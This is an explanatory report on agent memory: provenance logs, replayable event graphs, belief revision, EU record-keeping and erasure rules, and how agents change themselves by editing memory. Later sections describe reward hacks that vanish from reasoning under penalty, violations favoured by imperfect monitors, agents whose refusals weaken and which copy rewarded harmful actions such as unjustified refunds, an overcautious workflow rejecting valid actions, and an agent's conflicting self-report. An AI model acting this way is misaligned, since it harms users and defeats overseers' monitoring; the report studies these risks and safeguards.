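2. The saved context window for that call includes the fact "Lyon team runs payment service (from 2 May)".
3. The search record shows that the harness looked up the payment service in the graph and skipped the link to Orsay, which had ended.
4. The Lyon fact points to the diary entry of 2 May.
5. The entry points to that day's transcript, which contains the Lyon team's own announcement.

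This history of where a fact came from, together with the record of what the agent later derived from it, is the fact's provenance. The developer can reconstruct it only if the system kept four kinds of record:

| Record | What it settles on 5 May | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each fact | Lyon itself announced the handover | The fact might come from an old wiki page |
| Version of each fact | The Orsay link had ended before the search | A later review may have rewritten the note the agent read |
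| Search results | The harness found the Lyon fact | Nobody can tell a failed search from an ignored note |
| Full context window | Only the graph fact named Lyon | The name might come from the standing instructions |

Sources matter because some deserve more trust than others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat its own observation differently from a claim by an untrusted agent. The header rule comes from a test the agent ran itself, while the wiki page repeats what someone else wrote.

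The last row is easy to neglect. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour, and warns that outdated or wrongly scoped information can guide an action while remaining hidden. For example, the diary might hold the correct entry about Lyon while an automatic summary in the context window still names Orsay, so anyone who inspected only the diary would miss the error.

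A useful trace also includes what the agent ruled out. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit in Olympia, recommends storing failed actions and rejected hypotheses as well as facts. In the web shop example, the agent would record that the header was present on 5 May. Otherwise the developer may wonder whether the agent checked, and the next agent may check again.

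### A log from which the graph is rebuilt

Most harnesses add logging after the rest of the system works, so the records are scattered and incomplete. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system whose design starts from the log. Software can add events to the log but never change or delete them. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, a time, and the name of whatever produced it. It can also point to the event that triggered it.

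ActiveGraph computes the graph by applying the events in order:

Gₙ = apply(Gₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth event, Gₙ is the graph after that event, and G₀ is empty. Part of the web shop's log might look like this:

| Event | Content | Triggered by |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Save the diary entry of 10 March | – |
| 42 | Create the link "Orsay runs payment service" | 41 |
| 87 | Save the diary entry of 2 May | – |
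| 88 | End the Orsay link | 87 |
| 89 | Create the link "Lyon runs payment service" | 87 |

A developer can see the graph as it stood on 30 April by applying only the first 86 events. Zep's timestamps let a developer reconstruct facts in a similar way. ActiveGraph's log also records the agent's goal, its rules, its tool calls and everything it produced, so a developer can see which instructions were in force when the agent used a fact.

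An ActiveGraph agent runs through small programs called behaviours rather than a central script. Each behaviour checks the graph for a particular pattern, such as an unanswered question. When it finds that pattern, it may call a model or a tool, and it adds the result to the log, which can trigger other behaviours. Nakajima acknowledges that such chains could continue forever, and therefore caps the number of events, the number of model calls and the total cost.

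*L3M* (2026) describes a harness with a similar log, from which software computes everything the model sees, so a developer can recover an old context window without having saved it separately. The harness also stores each decision before it starts the model call, tool or message that the decision authorises. If the web-shop agent's computer crashed just after the message to Lyon went out, the log would already contain the decision to send it.

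### Replay and branching

An ordinary program normally gives the same result when rerun on the same input, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently. ActiveGraph therefore saves every response. It computes a short code, or hash, from the whole request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name and the available tools. When a replay produces a request with the same hash, the software returns the saved response instead of calling the model. This reproduces the earlier run but doesn't make the model more predictable.

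By default, a replay makes a new model call wherever the request has changed. A strict replay instead compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. For example, it can catch a behaviour that reads the computer's clock directly, because the time will differ on the second run. Developers are supposed to avoid such code, but nothing checks for it until the replay.

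A developer can also start a branch, or fork, from any event. The branch shares the log up to that point and then continues on its own. If a run has 200 steps and the developer changes a setting at step 150, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. In the web shop, the developer could branch just before the agent searches its memory on 5 May, remove the Lyon fact, and see whom the agent writes to. The developer would have to disconnect the mail system first, since a live branch could send a real message.

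Model calls after the branching point can also differ by chance, so Nakajima overstates the case in saying that comparing the two logs reveals exactly what differs as a consequence of the change. The developer would need several branches with the fact and several without it. If the agent writes to Lyon in ten out of ten branches with the fact and one out of ten without it, the fact almost certainly influenced the choice. If it writes to Lyon every time in both groups, it has another source for the name.

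Branches also differ in whether they receive entries added to the original log after the branching point. *AgileLog* (2026) describes a shared log that supports both kinds. A branch that keeps receiving new entries suits an agent that tests fraud detection against current transactions. An investigation of 5 May would need a branch that stops at the branching point, because news that arrived on 6 May could change the agent's choice.

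### What the worked case demonstrated

Nakajima's example is a program that researches companies for investors. For each of three companies, it generates questions, reads documents, extracts claims with supporting evidence, looks for contradictions and risks, and writes a memo. The log has 671 events, including the results of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The software builds a graph of 93 objects and 76 relations from these events. The objects include 24 questions, 25 claims, 25 pieces of evidence and one contradiction.

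One claim is that Northwind Robotics' third-quarter revenue grew 28% to $42 million. Its record identifies the behaviour that created it, the event that triggered that behaviour, and the model request that produced the text. Links connect the claim to the question it addresses, the document it came from and the evidence for it. Nakajima regards this chain as the real product, rather than the memo.

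The case shows that the log alone is enough to rebuild such a chain, and that two runs of the example produce byte-identical logs. But identical logs are expected, because the example replays model and tool responses that come with the software and uses no live model. Nakajima does not claim that ActiveGraph improves an agent's accuracy, and did not test whether the chain helps people find mistakes. The argument that branching would let an agent test and undo changes to itself is also untested so far.

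AI Engineer (2026) calls ActiveGraph experimental. It can't yet compress old parts of the log, so it has to replay a run of a million events in full. Nakajima also leaves open how to order events when several agents write to one graph at the same time.

### Versions of facts, and rules for revising them

A system can also attach the history to each fact. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, describes Kumiho, a commercial graph memory that saves each version of a memory as a revision and never changes it. A movable tag marks the current revision. When Lyon takes over the payment service, Kumiho would save a new revision, connect it to the old one with a "Supersedes" link, and move the tag to it. An agent would then get the Orsay revision only if it asked for old ones.

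"Depends_On" links connect conclusions to the facts they rely on. Suppose the agent has written a checklist that ends with "if the release still fails, write to Orsay". When the fact about Orsay changes, Kumiho can follow the links and flag the checklist for review. This is an advantage over a folder of text files with a version history, which shows that a line changed but not which other files relied on it. But Kumiho can trace only the dependencies that somebody recorded. Unless the harness also logs its searches, the revisions don't show which ones the model read.

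Kumiho's rules for changing facts come from the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory sets conditions, or postulates, that any rational change of beliefs should satisfy. These are four of them, with the web shop as the example:

| Postulate | Requirement | In the web shop | In Kumiho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The revised beliefs include the new one | Lyon runs the payment service | Yes |
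| Consistency | The revised beliefs don't contradict each other, provided the new one is consistent | Orsay can't also be in charge | Yes |
| Relevance | A belief goes only if it contributed to the conflict | The header rule stays | Yes |
| Recovery | Removing a belief and adding it back restores everything that went with it | See below | No |

Recovery can bring back a belief without new evidence for it. Suppose the agent stops believing that any team runs the payment service. It must also give up the belief that Orsay runs it, since that would imply that some team does. If the agent later learns that some team does run the service, Recovery would bring back the belief about Orsay, although nobody has mentioned Orsay. Park rejects the postulate because Kumiho keeps old revisions anyway, so a person who wants the Orsay fact can retrieve it deliberately.

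Park proves that Kumiho's operations satisfy seven postulates, for a simple logic in which every belief is a plain triple, and leaves two others as open questions. The software also passed all 49 test scenarios. These results show that Kumiho follows its rules, but not that the facts in it are true. The Success postulate can make this problem worse, because it requires Kumiho to accept a new belief even if it is false.

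*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief revision, lists two criticisms of AGM that apply here. AGM doesn't record where a belief came from, and it always gives new information priority over existing beliefs. Kumiho's links to sources address the first criticism but not the second. In the old wiki page example, Success requires the system to accept Orsay, and Consistency then requires it to drop Lyon, the same mistake Zep could make. To prevent this, the system has to compare the two sources before applying the rules, an approach the Olympia statement calls provenance-aware conflict resolution.

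Park also reports that Kumiho correctly declined 97.5% of LoCoMo's adversarial questions, and attributes this to the graph containing no fabricated information. That explanation is doubtful, because a language model writes the summaries in the graph and can get them wrong. The model also invents scenarios in which a memory might be useful later, and Kumiho indexes these with the summary to make the memory easier to find. The scenarios may well help the search, but a developer tracing a decision must be able to tell them from things that happened.

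Another test, LoCoMo-Plus, shows that an answer can be wrong even when its trace leads to a correct source. The test checks whether a system applies something from an old conversation without a direct reminder. By Park's count, Kumiho answered 93.3% of 401 questions correctly. When the benchmark's developers ran it themselves, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s, still far above the best published baseline of 45.7%. Park's figures imply 27 wrong answers, and in about 21 of them Kumiho had found the right memory.

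### Reasons the model gives and causes of what it does

All these traces show what text was in the model's context window and what the model wrote next, but not which part of that text caused the output. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over its stored memory, retrieved text, summaries and weights, and people can't read the weights as they can the rest.

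An agent's diary may not fill this gap, because the reasons it records may not be the real ones. On 5 May the agent might write, "asked Lyon because the team took over the payment service on 2 May". The model generated this sentence in the same way as the rest of its output, and the real cause might have been that Lyon came first in an alphabetical list of contacts. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches what produced the action.

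The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. More of their work may therefore leave no written trace. AISI also reports that newer models have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to, but this ability is weaker evidence of what they do when nobody asks. AISI still considers visible reasoning worth protecting, because other methods can't yet fully replace it.

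Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in question are called reward hacks, ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

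| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would fall only from 89 to 80. That drop is much smaller than the 61% fall in words about hacking, so the model probably also wrote less, on average, about each hack it mentioned. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

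In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google used a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The company cites the case as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, the penalty is 20, and the monitor catches one violation in five. If the agent can finish the task only by breaking the rule, breaking it earns an average of 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points, while obeying it earns none.

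Training on this reward favours the violation. It can also favour reasoning that tends to lead to the violation, such as an argument that the rule doesn't apply in this case, even though nobody grades the argument. Baum's analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens. If it does, the written reasoning could actually lead to the action and still mislead a reader, because training selected the argument for its results, not its soundness.

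### From reasoning text to diaries

These studies concern the text that models write while working on a task. Extending their findings to diaries is an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction.

Diaries are probably less faithful in one respect, because an agent often writes the entry after it knows the outcome. If it guesses that a header is missing and turns out to be right, it can easily write that it "identified the missing header". An entry is also far shorter than the reasoning, so it leaves out most of the hesitations and dead ends that might help a reader judge how the agent reached its decision.

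On the other hand, a developer can check much of a diary against the transcript. For example, they can look there for the two header tests mentioned in the 3 March entry. The agent's stated reason for a choice is harder to check, so a diary can be a useful summary of what an agent did but poor evidence of why.

Developers can use branches to test a diary directly. A developer could run the decision of 5 May many times, with Lyon first in the contact list in half the branches and last in the others. The developer would also remove the diary entry about Lyon from half of each group. If the position in the list determines whom the agent writes to, but its new diary entries give the handover as the reason, those entries are unfaithful. The test takes many model calls, but it doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

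Google's case also suggests that companies should be careful about how they use diaries. If a developer trains a model to write diaries with fewer admitted shortcuts, the model may learn to leave shortcuts out of the diary while still taking them. It seems safer to judge the agent's work from the transcript and results, and to treat admissions in the diary as useful information.

### Notes compared with weight updates

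The Olympia statement records a panel's argument that symbolic memory, such as a graph of facts, is explainable and memory in a model's weights is not. The argument is right about what the memory contains, but the weights still determine how the model uses a fact, so a graph makes only the stored facts behind a decision explainable.

A choice is even harder to trace if the model has been trained on the notes. Suppose the shop had fine-tuned its model on the three diary entries, and the model then wrote to Orsay. A developer who had kept the training files and every version of the weights could list the entries that might have influenced the choice, but couldn't trace it to any one of them.

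To measure the influence of one entry, the developer would have to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. For three sentences this takes little compute, but the compute adds up if the training is long and the investigation has to test many entries. With a text memory, the developer removes the entry in a branch and makes a few model calls.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

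Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor the system in use.

The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields for stand-alone high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the web-shop agent, which maintains a retailer's software, probably wouldn't.

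These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are in force, and the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, and notes a grace period for some systems already on the market. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 12 among the duties the original proposal postponed.

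A diary wouldn't satisfy Article 12 by itself, because the recording has to be automatic and an agent can fail to write an entry. An event log fits the requirement much better. The article only requires events to be recorded, so a provider could comply without keeping any account of the model's reasoning.

### Erasure and the facts derived from an entry

A log that never deletes anything can conflict with the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. People can ask an organisation to delete their personal data in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. Exceptions include data that the law requires the organisation to keep.

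The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The AI Act and data protection law each make an exception for the other, so it may be unclear which prevails during those six months. After that, a company that keeps the logs does so by choice, and it can't cite the Act's minimum period as a reason to refuse to delete them.

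Suppose the Lyon team's announcement of 2 May included the name and mobile number of an engineer, Claire Morel. She later leaves and asks the shop to erase them. The agent had copied the number into its diary. From there the number spread to a fact in the graph, a summary from an offline review, the embeddings of all these texts, and the saved context window of every session that loaded one of them. Deleting the diary entry leaves all the other copies in place.

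*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends that systems storing personal information let users delete both memories and the dependency links between them. The order matters, because the links are also the way to find the copies. A careful deletion could go like this:

1. Follow the links from the announcement to everything the agent derived from it.
2. Search for the name and number as well, in case the system failed to record a link.
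3. Delete the number and the name wherever they occur, including in branches, saved context windows and backups.
4. Recompute the summaries and embeddings that contained them.
5. Delete the links that could still identify Morel, and record that a deletion took place without repeating what it removed.

The shop has to delete derived facts about Morel, such as "Call Morel about payment errors", even if a model wrote them. It can keep "The Lyon team runs the payment service", which isn't about Morel, but a later investigator will find part of the source blank and may trust the fact less than they should. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping an edited version of the announcement that includes the handover and its date but leaves out the engineer's details.

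In a log like ActiveGraph's, such an edit also affects replay. If a later request to the model included the number, removing it changes the request's hash, so the software no longer finds the saved response. The default mode would make a new model call, and a strict replay would stop there. The shop could no longer replay that part of the run exactly.

A common way to limit the damage is to store personal details outside the log and keep only a reference to them in it, or to encrypt them with a separate key for each person and destroy the key on request. This preserves the order of events, but a replay can't reproduce a prompt that needs the missing text. Kumiho partly does this by keeping raw conversations on the user's own storage, but the summaries in its graph can also contain personal details.

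If the shop has already trained a model on the diary, deleting the text doesn't change the model's weights. The model might still produce Morel's number, and the surest remedy is to return to a version from before that training and retrain it without the entry.

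## How an agent changes itself by editing its memory

The web-shop agent's behaviour on 5 May depends on its weights and on the text in its context window, some of which comes from earlier sessions. An agent that adds to its memory or deletes a line from its diary can therefore change how it acts in later sessions, even though its weights stay the same.

An ordinary program also changes its later behaviour when it saves its settings, but an agent writes its own notes in plain language, and the model that reads them can treat almost any sentence as a reason to act. A new session also has little to check the notes against. A person who finds an old note saying "write to Orsay" may remember that Orsay has handed the service over, but the agent has only what its memory and tools supply.

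*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as four parts that can all change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. After each task, an update rule revises these parts using the transcript and the feedback. By this definition, an agent that adds a diary entry has modified itself, just like one that retrains its weights. Because the definition is so broad, how much later behaviour an edit affects matters more in practice than whether the edit counts as self-modification.

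### How far an edit reaches

| Edited text | Example in the web shop | Later behaviour it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The Lyon team runs the payment service" | Tasks that involve the payment service |
| Strategy | "Check what a service requires before changing the release script" | Most releases |
| Standing instruction | "If the tests pass, release without asking" | Every session, because the harness loads it at the start |
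| Rule for writing memory | "Record only failures" | Every later entry, and every session that reads one |

A bad standing instruction can do more harm than a false fact, because it can remove a human check from every release, whereas a false fact about Lyon causes a few messages to go to the wrong people. Agents already edit standing instructions. When one agent wrote its rule about the serial device into AGENTS.md, it changed the standing instructions of every agent on the project.

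Rules for writing to memory can have large effects on an agent, as the rule "record only failures" did on Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. People wrote that rule, but agents also write rules of this kind, including those in Claude Fable 5's index file.

The table is only a rough guide, because a sentence's reach depends on how the agent uses it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that the same text can serve as a fact in one task and as an instruction in another. "The Lyon team answers within an hour" is a fact about the team, but an agent might treat it as an instruction to wait an hour before trying anything else.

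### Changing the rules of memory

The same paper describes learning through memory as two loops. The inner loop changes what is in the memory:

Mₜ₊₁ = T(Mₜ, eₜ; πₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory at time t, eₜ is the new experience, and πₜ is the policy, meaning the rules for what to write, merge, look up and delete. T carries out the change. The outer loop changes the policy:

πₜ₊₁ = U(πₜ, F)

F is the feedback from a series of later tasks, and U is the method for revising the policy in response.

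The web-shop agent goes through the inner loop when it adds the entry about Lyon. Suppose its policy is to delete notes it hasn't opened for a month. It deletes the header entry in April, and the checkout release fails in May. If the agent then changes its policy to keep all notes on failed releases for a year, it has gone through the outer loop.

It is hard to work out which rule caused the failure, because by May the header entry is gone and nothing in the agent's memory connects the failure to the deletion. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The deletion rule may still have been right on the whole, since it also removed hundreds of other notes, most of which the agent may never have needed.

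The paper distinguishes three ways of using feedback. An agent can store it as new experience under fixed rules, as Reflexion does. Developers can use it to train the rules before release and then freeze them. Or the agent can keep revising its rules while in use. This last method can change the agent the most, but it is also the hardest to check because the rules can change after they are tested.

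According to the paper, linking the two loops offers a route toward recursive self-improvement, in which agents also get better at learning. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim, because in Continual-ARC better rules for keeping notes greatly reduced the feedback needed on familiar puzzles but barely reduced it on new ones. An agent that only rewrites its memory may therefore improve mainly at familiar tasks.

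### Anthropic's contract test

Anthropic has tried a small version of the outer loop on a simulated company acquisition from a legal benchmark. Claude had to write a briefing on a set of contracts, using a wiki that agents had built from them. 机器之心 describes a procedure with roughly these steps:

1. Agents built the wiki under basic instructions, which didn't mention that contract terms were important.
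2. Claude wrote the briefing, which covered 41 of the 57 facts on the marking list, or 72%.
3. Claude reviewed the failures and proposed changes to the instructions for building the wiki.
4. Agents rebuilt the wiki under the new instructions, and Claude wrote a new briefing.

Claude recognised from the review that the contract terms mattered most. Under the new instructions, each contract has its own page that quotes its terms exactly. These pages replaced a shared table in which agents had overwritten each other's entries. Lorica reports that the rebuilt wiki captured all 57 facts.

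Better instructions could improve every wiki that agents build with them, while adding the 16 missing facts by hand would have repaired only one. But the test doesn't measure this benefit, because the marking list was the same before and after. If the review revealed which facts were missing, Claude could have fitted the instructions to them. A stronger test would apply the new instructions, unchanged, to a different acquisition. They would probably still help, since separate pages and exact quotations aren't specific to these contracts.

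Several things also changed at once, so the source of the gain is unclear. Separate pages stop agents from overwriting each other, but an ordinary database lock on the shared table would do the same.

Anthropic chose the task and the marking list, and Claude could not change what counted as success. An agent that revises its memory rules in everyday use rarely has such a list. It has to rely on user ratings or its own judgement, and either can lead it to choose the wrong rule.

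### OmegaClaw's honesty audits

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw, an agent developed at SingularityNET that combines ordinary language models with AtomSpace, a symbolic store that the agent can inspect, revise and reason over. Its developers wrote most of OmegaClaw's core in MeTTa, a programming language designed for self-modification. According to the article's subtitle, the agent found a mistake in the mathematics of its honesty module and reprogrammed itself.

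The conversation began with a paper on when honesty benefits an intelligent system, which Goertzel had produced mostly with language models. The agent objected that the paper assumed a system could detect its own false beliefs. In an earlier audit, the agent had recorded seven beliefs about itself, and a colleague's questions later exposed errors the audit had missed. According to the agent, each belief agreed with the notes in the same part of memory, and the contradictions appeared only when someone compared different parts. It therefore proposed audits on a fixed schedule, since an agent can't start an audit in response to a contradiction it hasn't noticed.

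Goertzel then added a theorem that bounds total dishonesty. The bound is a fraction with denominator λθ − B, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden contradictions that audits expose, and B reflects the cost of honest repair, so the theorem is useful only if λθ is greater than B. If audits expose a tenth of the contradictions, the penalty has to be more than ten times B, and if they expose none, no penalty is large enough.

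The evidence that OmegaClaw reprogrammed itself is weak. A few days later, Goertzel asked whether the agent could add such audits to its own code. It replied that it had already built and validated the parts, and it offered to activate them. They were not running in its continuous loop, so by its own account the audits had not yet changed how it worked.

Even that account comes from the agent's messages, and the figures in them conflict. The agent first wrote that five of its seven beliefs were inflated and that only the outside challenge exposed them. It later wrote that the challenge had caught two of seven, and gave θ as 0.286, which is 2/7. But θ is a share of the hidden errors, so if five beliefs were false and the challenge caught two, θ should be 0.4. The conversation shows that an agent can suggest a sensible check on its own memory, but not that it made the change or that the check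 works.

### Lessons that weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They call such a decline misevolution. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing bugs in real software and drew strategies from its attempts. The team then asked it for harmful code, first without the strategies and then with them in its context window.

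A second experiment changed the workflow instead of the memory. A program called AFlow had 20 rounds to improve the steps that Qwen2.5-72B followed on short programming problems. In both experiments, the team also tried adding a caution to the prompt. They told the coding agent that memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. The caution for the workflow was to pay attention to safety when choosing between answers.

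| Result on requests for harmful code (%) | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points even though its weights stayed the same. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced harmful code, so it presumably either tried and failed or wrote something harmless.

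Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. That seems plausible, because refusing never fixes a bug, so strategies learned from fixing bugs probably all encourage the agent to finish the task. But the experiment compares the strategies with no memory, not with unrelated text of the same length, so some of the drop could come from the large amount of extra text in the context window.

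The improved workflow, which generated three answers and selected one, also looked harmless. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this by printing messages, apparently because the first was more detailed. Self-editing can also make an agent too cautious. The customer-service workflow of Yu and colleagues accumulated so many safety checks that it rejected valid actions.

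Saved programs carry a related risk. The team gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and could lead the agent to save a tool, while the second needed more care. For example, an agent might save a tool for unpacking archives and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong across eight models. Sometimes the tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The agents might have made some of the same mistakes with newly written tools. Still, an agent that stores programs, as the best note-keepers in Continual-ARC did, should check that they are secure as well as correct.

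### Shortcuts that earned good ratings

An agent can also learn from its memory to please its raters instead of doing its job. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one medical case, a user reported having been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a history of earlier successes to draw on, offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

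The test covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. With the histories in memory, they acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with 0% without memory. A caution like the one for the coding agent reduced the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these figures measure how readily models copied a rewarded pattern, not how often agents meet such patterns in real work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

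In a longer simulation, the history developed by itself as a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of conversation. The team gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

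By contrast, models that trained their own weights became less safe gradually. One simulated history with ten test requests is too little evidence that memory usually fails suddenly, but it shows that a single episode can have a large effect.

### When a safety test stops applying

Developers normally test an agent's safety before release, when its memory is empty or nearly empty. Such a test would have recorded the coding agent's 99.4% refusal rate but missed the later drop in refusals. Repeating the test helps only if it is done often enough, since the customer-service agent would have passed at round 50 and failed ten rounds later.

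Testers can't cover every possible memory in advance. With only 20 notes that may each be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations. Testers can write plausible memories, but these may differ from what an agent accumulates over months with real customers. Testing agents regularly during use relies on their real memories instead, but it costs more, and those memories may contain private data that outside testers shouldn't see.

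Learning after release can also weaken other precautions. Some developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data. An agent that finds the same material online and saves it can recover some of what they removed, although the filtering still limits what the model can do unaided.

### How a new belief can change a goal

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that learning can change what an agent's goals mean in practice, even if nobody edits the goals. Herd expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to have memory because it is so useful. A person who couldn't form new memories could do simple office tasks from written instructions but would struggle with most knowledge work.

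Beliefs about the world affect how anyone pursues a goal. Herd's example is a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people could likewise conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion in its memory. The wording of its goal would stay the same, but the agent would apply it very differently.

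The web shop could run into an everyday version of this. Suppose its agent has a standing instruction never to send customer data outside the company. While arranging a meeting, the agent writes in its diary that the Lyon team's contractors are part of the company, which is reasonable for deciding whom to invite. Later, the agent reads the note and sends the contractors customer data, even though it never edited the instruction.

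Herd thinks such learning would be difficult to block without also blocking useful learning. The ability that lets an agent remember where to file a report also lets it remember a new definition of "person", or a way to hide its actions. A filter would have to predict how each new belief will interact with each goal. Herd also thinks reflection might make an agent's values more consistent, which could be good or bad depending on the values it arrives at.

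There is little direct evidence. Herd mentions reports that chatbots, perhaps helped by a memory feature, claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but Herd did not verify these reports. More careful experiments by Shao and colleagues show agents refusing less often or copying rewarded actions, but not reinterpreting a goal. Herd suggests testing the idea in simulated text worlds, where researchers could let an agent form new beliefs without waiting for more capable systems.

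In 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning in this way. Some agents now do, at least in a limited form, by deciding what to write in a memory folder.

### Reading and undoing text

Lorica gives the usual reply to these worries, that text is easier to check and correct than weights. A developer can delete one bad note, whereas restoring an earlier copy of the weights also removes everything else the model has learned since.

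Some of the misevolution results support this reply. In the 40 cases, the same models gave no unsafe answers without memory, so deleting the misleading histories would have solved the problem. Self-training left one model with a score of 59.5% on a safety test, and extra safety training raised it only to 62.75%, still below its original level.

But a person who can read a note may still be unable to predict its effect. The coding agent's strategies came from ordinary bug fixes, and a reviewer would probably have found nothing alarming in them. The team discovered the fall in refusals only when it ran a safety test.

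Companies may also use agents that change more than text. If agents that update their weights become better at their jobs, as Qwen did on unfamiliar puzzles, developers will have a commercial reason to use them despite the loss of readable records.

### Safeguards on an agent's own edits

Shao and colleagues found that adding a caution restored only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points by which the coding agent's refusal rate had fallen. They also tested a safety instruction for agents that turn software from the internet into tools. On 371 samples containing hidden malicious code, the instruction raised refusals from 7.3% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because every sample was malicious, the test doesn't show how often the instruction would make an agent reject safe software.

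Their checklist for deployed agents recommends several stronger controls that the study didn't test:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Evidence from the misevolution study |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of changes to goals or safety rules | Openly harmful edits | None |
| Safety tests before an edit takes effect | Edits that cause measurable harm | Tests detected the fall in refusals, but did not control which edits took effect |
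| Saved versions and rollback | Lasting damage to the memory | Indirect: the models gave no unsafe answers in the 40 cases without memory |

Developers can also make an agent's core instructions read-only. *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide to Anthropic's service for running agents, recommends this setting for any memory store the agent doesn't need to change. The harness has to enforce it, since an agent can ignore a written request not to edit a file. An agent that follows the diary note about the contractors would still bypass the protected rule on customer data. The protection is even weaker if an offline review can move the agent's notes into the text it reads first in every session, because those notes then influence the agent almost as widely as the core instructions do.

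A human reviewer can catch edits that are clearly wrong. ZenML describes Anthropic's review agents as proposing improvements to memory, so a person could decide whether to accept them. But if an agent makes 200 edits a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and reviewers in a hurry tend to approve edits. A developer could save time by limiting review to standing instructions and memory rules, but this would miss harmful facts and strategies, such as the association between refunds and good ratings.

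Developers can test an agent before and after an edit, so they don't have to guess the edit's effect. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes Recuris, a system in which a second agent proposes changes to rules and skills after failures, and the changes must pass validation before they are adopted. The tests need to cover safety as well as performance, since an edit that makes an agent put more priority on finishing its tasks may raise its performance scores while making it less safe. They also need to include enough tasks to catch rare failures. If an edit causes a failure in 1% of cases, a test with 100 independent tasks has a 37% chance of missing it, and the developer needs about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of catching it.

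If a problem gets through anyway, a developer can restore a saved version, such as the old copy that an offline review leaves in place. If an agent stays unsafe once it has become unsafe, the developer can find the last safe version by testing the middle one, discarding half of the remaining versions, and repeating. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 versions.

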